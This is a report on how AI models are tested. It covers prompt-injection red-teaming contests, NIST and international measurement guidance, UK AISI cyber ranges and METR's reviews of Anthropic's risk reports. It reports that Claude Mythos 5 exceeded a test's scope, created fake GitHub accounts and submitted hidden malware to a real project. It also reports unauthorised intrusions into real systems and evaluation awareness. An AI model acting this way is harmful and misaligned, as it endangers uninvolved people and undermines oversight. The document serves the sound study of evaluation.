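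The participants made 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the scenarios that counted towards the results, but on Opus 4.5 in only 13. A model's score on a test of scientific reasoning was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues think that how a developer trains its models matters more.

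These rates are not comparable with CAISI's 81%, because the contest divided successes by all attempts, including those by beginners and those that participants made while still working out an approach. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time by this measure, but 4.7% of the time in the single-attempt test with strong attacks that The Decoder reported.

Within the contest, however, the organisers fixed nearly everything apart from the attacks. They used the same judges and pool of participants for every model. The scenarios were also the same, except that three models that could not process images skipped the eight in which agents operated a screen. The organisers scrambled the model names differently for each participant, so nobody could target a particular company. The interface preselected a model for each participant, in effect at random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

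### What uneven effort does to the ranking

Participants could still switch between models as they liked, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. So even though each model had a similar number of attackers, a few skilled people may have spent their time on some models and not others. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 received 12,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was added partway through.

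An invented example shows how this can distort a ranking. Two models have the same weaknesses, and each receives 12,000 attempts. Attempts that use a certain template succeed 10% of the time, and all others 1%. Somebody discovers the template after 3,000 attempts on the first model and after 9,000 on the second, and everybody uses it from then on. The overall success rates are 7.8% and 3.3%, so the first model appears more than twice as vulnerable as the second.

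Successes against several models rose sharply at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective strategy and reused it. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and every successful attack in that group came from a single participant. The organisers removed only exact copies, so near-copies counted separately. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns more generally that a larger number of successful attacks may be one attack repeated.

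Dziemian and colleagues reply that the models' ranking stayed largely stable throughout the contest, and that the success rate of attacks on a model was not clearly related to its number of attackers. Uneven effort is unlikely to explain a seventeenfold difference between the top and bottom of the ranking, but it could easily explain the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1.3%.

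They also compared the models on the same set of attacks. They selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models, leaving out the screen-based attacks for models that could not process images. Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, previously the least robust, had a rate of 45%, compared with 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. This check has its own bias, because most of the attacks had first succeeded against the weaker models.

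The reruns also showed that attacks transfer mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. The 44 attacks in the selection that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may exaggerate the transfer. Still, a regulator that compiled its list from attacks on weak models would probably wrongly conclude that strong ones were safe. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests particularly for models that already resist known attacks.

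### Turning contest attacks back into a fixed test

Repeating a contest for every new model would be expensive, so developers use the attacks from past contests as benchmarks. An earlier contest, held by UK AISI with Gray Swan (2025) in spring 2025, produced 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. By July 2026 Anthropic had retired the benchmark based on that contest, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Anthropic replaced it with 1,130 attacks from a newer Gray Swan contest.

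The organisers try to slow this ageing. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* announced quarterly contests with new scenarios. Each developer gets the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones to train defences, and the organisers withhold the rest to avoid contamination. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

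Even a fresh benchmark of this kind tests a new model mainly with attacks that people wrote for other models, as did the CAISI test that produced the 11% figure. Anthropic marked the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable because that model had been in the contest, so participants could write attacks for it, a disadvantage that Claude Opus 5 did not have.

Anthropic also tested its models with attackers that refine their attacks. For coding, it used a Gray Swan program that had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. For browser agents, it used attacks by professional red-teamers. The table gives results without additional safeguards.

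| Model | Contest attacks: success within 15 attempts | Coding: successful attempts | Browser: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 3.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 is the worst of the four on the stored attacks and the best on both other tests. Mythos 5 is nearly as good as Opus 5 on the stored attacks, but in the browser the red-teamers' attacks succeeded against it eight times as often as against Opus 5. This comparison is less clean than CAISI's because the scenarios and the kind of agent changed along with the attacks. Still, a buyer who saw only the first column would choose the wrong model for browsing. Anthropic's additional safeguards for its browser products reduced the success rate to zero for three of the models and to 0.08% for Opus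 4.8, so the choice of model may matter less than the choice of settings.

The ranking of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models also differs between tests. On the contest attacks, Anthropic found Sol the most robust and Luna the least, with attack success rates of 20.0% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, Luna did best at 2.94% and Sol worst at 3.77%.

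### Where there is no attacker

All of this evidence comes from testing security against an adversary, where adaptation matters most. An attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail and then reuses it, so a test that samples known inputs will understate the danger. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers it impossible to prevent such attacks in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking them in specific cases.

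Many things regulators want to test involve no such opponent, such as how often a medical chatbot gives ordinary patients wrong advice, or whether a recruitment tool scores equally qualified men and women alike. Patients and job applicants do not usually search for the wording that makes the system fail. Regulators can measure both well with a fixed sample of real questions or applications, if it is large enough and kept up to date. A red team might find a strange application that the tool scores absurdly, and the developer should fix that, but it would be weak evidence of how the tool treats the thousands of people who apply normally.

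## NIST and the International Network standardise methods

A tester with a good sample of real questions must still decide such things as how many times to put each question to the model and how to mark the answers. Public bodies have recently written a good deal of guidance on these decisions, but very little of it specifies a test that a model has to take.

NIST has tested particular technologies since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification. But in a draft on its AI measurement work, it doubts that a single meaningful method could measure all of AI, and acknowledges that it cannot cover every application individually. It still runs some tests itself, including the AITE programme, which uses hidden questions. For other organisations, it mostly publishes voluntary guidance on how to test.

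### The draft on automated benchmarks

In January 2026 CAISI released a draft called NIST AI 800-2 for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. NIST took comments on the draft until the end of March and asked, among other things, which of its practices were established and which were emerging. The international network of testing bodies described below still cited the initial draft in its guide in July.

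The draft's three parts follow the order of the work. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by researchers at Princeton University, goes through them practice by practice. In the first part, evaluators decide what they want to learn and choose benchmarks that could provide that information. A team worried about rare disasters, for example, should look at a model's worst behaviour rather than its average.

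The second part covers the protocol, the code, the test run and the search for bugs. NIST wants a protocol to serve comparability, external validity, cost control and "performance optimization", its term for elicitation. These aims can conflict, for example when evaluators tune the prompt to each model. Evaluators therefore have to decide which aims to prioritise, and NIST asks them to document their settings.

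In the third part, evaluators analyse and report the results. They should consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the average, and should limit their claims to what the test supports. NIST lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. It also distinguishes two sources of chance variation in a score. A model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and a different set of questions would have given a different score.

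### Two kinds of accuracy

A second document, NIST AI 800-3, deals with the statistics of these two sources. According to NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the document in February 2026, evaluators often publish one percentage without making clear whether it measures benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

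The two estimates are often nearly the same number, but they differ in uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions, the model attempts each one *m* times, and its chance of answering question *i* correctly is *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. In the simplest case, the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: mean of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>) / (*n* · *m*)

generalised accuracy: variance of *p*<sub>*i*</sub> / *n* + mean of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>) / (*n* · *m*)

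In a hypothetical example, a model takes a benchmark of 100 questions. It always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time, so its average score over many runs is 70%.

| Standard error, in percentage points | One attempt per question | Ten attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Generalised accuracy | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Repeating the questions makes the first figure much more precise, but only new questions can do the same for the second. If another model scores 74% on the same benchmark after ten attempts per question, it is almost certainly better at these 100 questions, but it is far less clear that it is better at the subject. NIST found pairs of real models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A regulator usually cares about the subject, and so also has to assume that the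 questions resemble a random sample from it, which is hard to defend if the designers picked them by hand.

NIST proposes a technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model answers a question correctly depends on two numbers:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the model + easiness of the question

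The evaluator estimates all the abilities together and treats the questions' easiness as draws from a bell-shaped distribution. This often gives narrower margins of error than simple averages but requires more assumptions.

NIST applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was the hardest subject for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels were wrong.

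On another benchmark, the models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading small tables about penguins and judging whether logical arguments were valid. They answered the same question more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between table questions. A buyer could try to identify which table questions the model tends to get wrong and not use it for those. That would work less well for the logic questions, since the model might get the same one right one time and wrong the next.

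### An assessment for each organisation

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) moves further away from fixed tests. It describes how to build a customised assessment from several events, rather like a decathlon. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST took comments on the draft from August to October 2026.

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. NIST calls the parts of the assessment Events and Tools. These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

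In an invented example, a city housing office uses the stages to assess a chatbot it is considering for tenants' questions about repairs. It first states its objectives, which are that tenants get correct advice and that emergencies reach a member of staff. It then constructs three events: 300 past questions with an answer key, a day on which staff try to confuse the chatbot, and a month's trial with 50 tenants. When the office runs these in the third stage, the chatbot gets 94% of the past questions right, but a tenant in the trial who reports "a funny smell" in the kitchen gets advice on cleaning the drains instead of a warning about gas. In the last stage the office decides that the chatbot may answer routine questions but must pass anything about smells, smoke or water to a person.

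Two of these events are adaptive or take place in real use, and the stored questions would have missed the problem. But a library testing the same chatbot would build different events, so its results would not be comparable with the housing office's.

NIST had already tried such a mixture in its ARIA 0.1 pilot, which combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing (NIST, 2025). The pilot drew on expert annotators' judgements and the impressions of people who tried the systems. It merged these in "measurement trees" that users can customise, so users who weight the same evidence differently may get different summaries.

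### Why the proposed formal standard names no methods

NIST also wants a formal international standard on testing AI. To speed this up, it is writing a "zero draft", a preliminary text for a standards committee to start from. It will submit the draft to the committee that represents the United States in the joint AI work of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. After that, NIST will have no more influence than a typical contributor, according to its *Outline* (2025).

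The outline leaves specific methods to an appendix, which NIST calls a "necessarily incomplete catalog". NIST's main reason is that methods of testing AI change too quickly. Committees can take years to agree on a standard, and a benchmark chosen at the start could be useless by the time they finish. Another reason is that the standard is meant to apply to every sector and type of AI system, and few methods would suit them all. NIST also points out that formal verification of large models is generally impossible, and that many results will be probabilities.

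NIST uses "evaluation" for any documented judgement of whether something meets a set of criteria, and "testing" for one method of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Under these definitions, a benchmark is a test, while a virologist who improvises her questions for four weeks is carrying out an evaluation but not a test. Verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits its intended use. A Common Criteria laboratory that checks a router against the vendor's security target is mostly doing verification.

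NIST also acknowledges that simplifying a concept to measure it reliably may make the result less valid, which is why regulators want both approaches. To assess user satisfaction, for instance, evaluators could break it down into measurements that a program can collect, or they could ask the users. Asking users is usually slower and less precise, but it may be closer to what the organisation wanted to know.

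By the end of July 2026, NIST had published a full zero draft on documentation, but its zero draft on testing was still an outline, even though the standard avoids specific methods.

### The International Network's joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on answering in several languages, and on whether it made things up when working from a supplied text. In 2025 members tested two openly available models in ten languages, and then tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. These exercises were meant mainly to improve members' testing methods rather than to grade the models.

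Differences in set-up can change a result even when testers use the same questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several in its guide for outside testers. Companies that host the same model may limit how much text it can read at once, or store its weights at lower precision to save money, so their versions can differ materially in ability. Letting a model reason for longer before answering generally improves its scores. The Network therefore recommends a small trial run first, to check that the results roughly match published ones.

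The Network's guide grew out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and a list of agreed practices and open questions from February. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts. The guide also draws heavily on AI 800-2.

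### Identical scoring, different prompts

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants testers to score all models identically, using the same criteria and graders. It lets them vary the prompts when they want to measure each model's best performance.

A tester who is free to adjust the prompt until the score stops rising may end up with one that suits only the questions used to tune it. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Testers use two to five questions to explore, 70–80% to tune the prompt and the remaining 20–30% to measure the final score. CAISI took the same precaution in its hijacking experiment.

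This is a problem for small benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges, so a quarter is ten. If a model solves such challenges half the time, its score from ten attempts has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish most models. The Network does say that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more.

The rule also does not specify how much effort testers should put into each model. If a laboratory spends an afternoon on prompts for one model and a month on prompts for another, the second may come out ahead because the laboratory worked harder on it, even with identical scoring and fresh final questions. The Network asks testers to record every setting they tried and dropped, so that readers can judge whether the test was fair. But it sets no minimum effort, whereas the EU's Code of Practice at least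 suggests a number of days.

A grading program applied identically to every model can still undercount one model's failures and overcount another's, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues. The Network tells testers to compare the program's results with human judgements on a representative sample. To catch this kind of error, the sample would have to include enough answers from each model.

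### What the guide leaves out

The guide mainly covers how to run existing tests of ability that a program can mark. It excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, assessment by experts, and tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes the design of new tests, the interpretation of results, and human uplift studies, which measure whether AI helps people do a task better than they could with, say, an internet search.

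A regulator would need several of the omitted methods to answer its most serious questions, such as whether a chatbot would help a novice make a weapon or whether an attacker could take over an agent. Standards seem to have developed first where testing is easiest. CAISI also started with automated benchmarks, and AI 800-3 is about benchmarks too.

The danger is that regulators will require a method just because it already has a standard. The Network similarly warns that choosing to automate a test favours abilities that a machine can score over those the evaluator cares about.

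There is still a reasonable case for this order. The Network expects automated tests to be among the first that new outside testers run, and keeping logs or separating tuning questions from final ones is useful in harder tests too. CAISI has also moved on to a harder subject, uplift. In November 2026 it opened NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for AI. An uplift study needs human participants and a comparison group, so it can't be fully automated.

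### What the commenters wanted

The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a separate subject. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They divide reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, a model's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures.

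Consistency matters when two agents have the same average success rate. Suppose each completes 70% of 100 tasks, but the first always fails on the same 30 and the second fails at random. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 70 tasks and the second on about 17, because 0.7^5 is about 0.17. The first agent's owner can give the 30 failed tasks to a person, while the second agent's owner has to check everything.

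The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* therefore calls for repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers are promoting their own measurement framework and call their findings preliminary. But their argument does not require adopting the whole framework, and the statistical model in AI 800-3 separates the same two kinds of failure.

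TechNet (2025), a trade group of technology executives, praised NIST's zero draft for offering a framework "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". Its members include AI developers, who would have to run any prescribed tests and bear the consequences of the results, so they benefit from choosing their own tests.

TechNet's other requests were more prescriptive. It wanted NIST to move adversarial testing from the appendix to the main text and make it a core step for high-risk systems. It also asked for a common scale for the severity of flaws, and for a library of mathematically defined metrics that organisations could choose from and use to compare vendors. Common metrics also help sellers, who can quote figures that buyers recognise.

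Civil rights groups wanted actual requirements. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) applied the draft of AI 800-2 to language models that recommend homes, to see whether they steered buyers by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, reports that the most important decisions were the early ones about what to measure. An evaluator could follow every later step correctly and never look for discrimination. NFHA also found that people had to read the raw data to catch invented answers and faulty prompts that automated scoring missed.

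The signatories want NIST to require discrimination tests and post-release monitoring for systems used in areas such as housing, lending and employment. They campaign for stronger protection against discrimination, so they have little to enforce if a document lets testers choose what to test for.

### Passing and failing under a method standard

NFHA also asked NIST to say what an organisation should do if a test shows that a system is unfit for its purpose. All these documents have this difficulty because they describe how to obtain a result but do not set a score below which a product is unacceptable.

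Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, considers this a strength. He has seen organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment, but not that they assessed the right risk. NIST's draft discusses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target, and Marks thinks a pass mark would encourage this. He would rather managers asked what an evaluation proved and what it did not test. This is sound advice for a company deciding whether to buy a chatbot, but a regulator has to be able to refuse approval, and a firm that disputes the refusal will want to know which requirement it failed.

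The objection is weaker than it looks, because an inspector can check whether a tester followed a method. They can check, for example, whether the tester kept the final questions separate from the tuning questions and whether the report states the uncertainty of its results. A regulator could reject a report that fails either check. But these checks assess only the test, so a dangerous model with an excellent test report would pass.

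A regulator that adds a pass mark must also decide how to treat statistical uncertainty. Suppose the law requires a model to answer 90% of questions correctly, and it answers 276 out of 300 (92%) correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 95%. The model passes if only the measured score has to reach 90%, but fails if the regulator must be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%. A method standard can require the tester to calculate the interval, but it does not settle who should bear the risk that the measured score is wrong. The EU institutions argued for years about a similar question concerning car exhaust.

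A harder problem is that an organisation that writes its own objectives can make them easy. Vendors did this with their security targets under Common Criteria, and the remedy was the protection profile. A similar profile could work for AI in narrow areas, and NFHA is in effect asking for one for housing. Writing one for a general chatbot would be much harder, since nobody can list everything that customers will do with it.

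The Princeton comment suggests borrowing from aviation, where an aircraft system must meet a reliability target that depends on how serious a failure would be. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to address evaluation for certification, because insurers and regulators increasingly use the results. Neither NIST nor the Network has the authority to set binding targets for AI products, so a regulator that adopts their methods will have to set its own.

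## How the UK AI Security Institute and METR test frontier models

Two organisations that test frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, do much of their work with methods that the International Network's guide leaves out. UK AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 of these models by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian non-profit that tests models and reviews what companies claim about their safety.

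### From access agreement to report

An expert-led assessment begins with a negotiation, because the testers need access that only the developer can give. The two sides have to agree on which version of the model the testers get, whether the developer will switch off its safeguards, whether the testers may read internal documents and the model's written reasoning, and who may remove what from the published report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish. The companies had no other editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

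Next the testers write a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm and how. METR's threat model concerned AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the company that built them. METR grouped its findings under means, motive and opportunity. A test of whether criminals could use a model to break into a company needs a different threat model, in which a person gives the model a goal and initial access to the victim's network.

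Testers choose tasks based on the threat model. For the criminals, they might build an imitation of a company network and see how far the model gets. For the disloyal agent, they might check whether it can do something forbidden without the company's monitoring detecting it. The next step is elicitation, which includes deciding how much computation the model may use. UK AISI measures this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When it raised the limit for attacks on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, results improved by up to 59%.

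Experts examine the results as they come in. If a model stops halfway through attacking a test network, they read the log to find out whether it lacked the skill or one of its tools crashed. If a tool crashed, they repair it and rerun the test. If the model did something odd, they may write a new task to see whether it happens elsewhere. They then judge what the results mean, often against a danger threshold set by the developer, and write their report. METR's reports include a statement on whether a company removed information that mattered to the conclusions.

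### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

UK AISI tests models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

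UK AISI warned at the time that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. The network in this test had no defenders, and a model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. UK AISI therefore spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a weak path for models to find.

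On 1 December 2026, UK AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model had failed every time.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
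| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

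EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes several conditions that made the models' job easier. UK AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was watching for intruders, and the network was smaller than a typical company's. An early setup error also let the models reach internal resources that UK AISI had meant to block, although neither model obtained login credentials. Only a rerun on a corrected network would show how much the error helped. However, the network had no internet connection, so the models could not look anything up or download tools.

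OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. UK AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. Zero Energy mainly addresses the second condition, since it is meant to test whether models can find and use an attack path by themselves, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's definition doesn't settle whether an unmonitored network counts as hardened, so experts have to judge that.

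### What is fixed in a range and what adapts

Once UK AISI has built a range, testing on it mostly follows a fixed protocol. Every model attacks the same network with the same goal, and it either takes over the network or fails. No expert steers the attack, but the model can adapt by taking any route it finds. Experts use their judgement before the test, when they decide what a realistic company network looks like, and after it, when they read the logs. They also adapt from one range to the next, as UK AISI did after April.

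Leaving out the planted path makes a range more realistic, but it also makes failures harder to interpret, because nobody can be sure that a way in exists. If UK AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, it could not have told from the failures whether the model was too weak or the network had no way in. The Astra models got in, which showed that a way in existed.

Success rates can't rank those two models, because both are at the maximum. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of its predecessor's time and about 40% of the money. Time and cost remain useful measures after every model passes, though they depend partly on the developer's prices and on how fast its computers run.

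### How many months a range stays informative

The strongest models solved Zero Energy when UK AISI first ran it, so it was immediately obsolete as a test of whether they could break in at all. The Last Ones remained useful for longer because it is scored by the number of steps a model completes. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. UK AISI could therefore track 18 months of progress even though no model had finished the range.

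After April the range quickly became less useful for testing the strongest models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. With ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the difference between the April version's three successes and the newer version's six. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence that the model had improved, because the April version had never finished that range.

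The Last Ones can still measure weaker models. TechInformed describes a government test in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the downloadable model most capable of hacking, and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the difference in steps understates the gap in ability. A regulator could use the range for some time yet to measure how far downloadable models lag behind.

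UK AISI also estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts would take. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since beaten the projection. Even at the February rate, the length would more than double during the five months it took to build Zero Energy, and a range with tasks four times as long as today's models can manage would stay beyond new models for less than ten months. By comparison, Europe's old car emissions cycle went about two decades without an amendment.

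### When a test reached real people

UK AISI's cyber tests in July 2026 still had an internet connection, unlike Zero Energy. That month, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

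In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. The Record reports that it researched the developers' public profiles, created several accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub using tools that hid its identity, and submitted a change with hidden malware. It then endorsed the change from its fake accounts. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it.

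UK AISI listed 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of real-world harm, according to a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

This is a drawback of open-ended testing. A model that answers multiple-choice questions can't write to strangers, but UK AISI had let the model choose its own route to the flag and given it the internet connection a real hacker would have. When testers attack a bank, the bank has agreed which systems they may touch, whereas the maintainer in this case had agreed to nothing and still had to defend against the attack.

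Cutting off a test's internet access helps only if it actually works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems without permission, all in tests built by a single partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

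In the July test, a model also acted more independently and deceptively in the real world than UK AISI had ever seen one do without specific prompting. Nobody had designed a test for this behavior. UK AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up report in October. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so evaluation awareness may explain part of the improvement.

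### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review assessed a written argument about models rather than the models themselves. In August, Anthropic had published a Risk Report on its models as of 15 July. One section covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

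Anthropic built the section on eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. Several others concern the models' aims. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything it does. Its reasons include experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and tests of the models themselves. Further claims cover safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would probably stop most harm from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. The last two are that it has considered enough threats and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned.

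In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

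This is weaker support than it may sound. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, the conclusion becomes outdated as they improve. METR published the review 14 weeks after the date the report covered.

Outsiders could not check an important part of the reasoning because the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept its conclusions.

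### What access changes

The most common objection to expert assessment is that the result depends on who does the work, for how long and with what access. METR's own reviews support the point about access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, but METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

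Earlier reviews drew on other mixes of evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its drafts both with and without redactions. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) combined non-public material with its own measurements of Opus 4.6, some of which came from unreleased tests.

In November METR published the results of a much deeper look at Anthropic's research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

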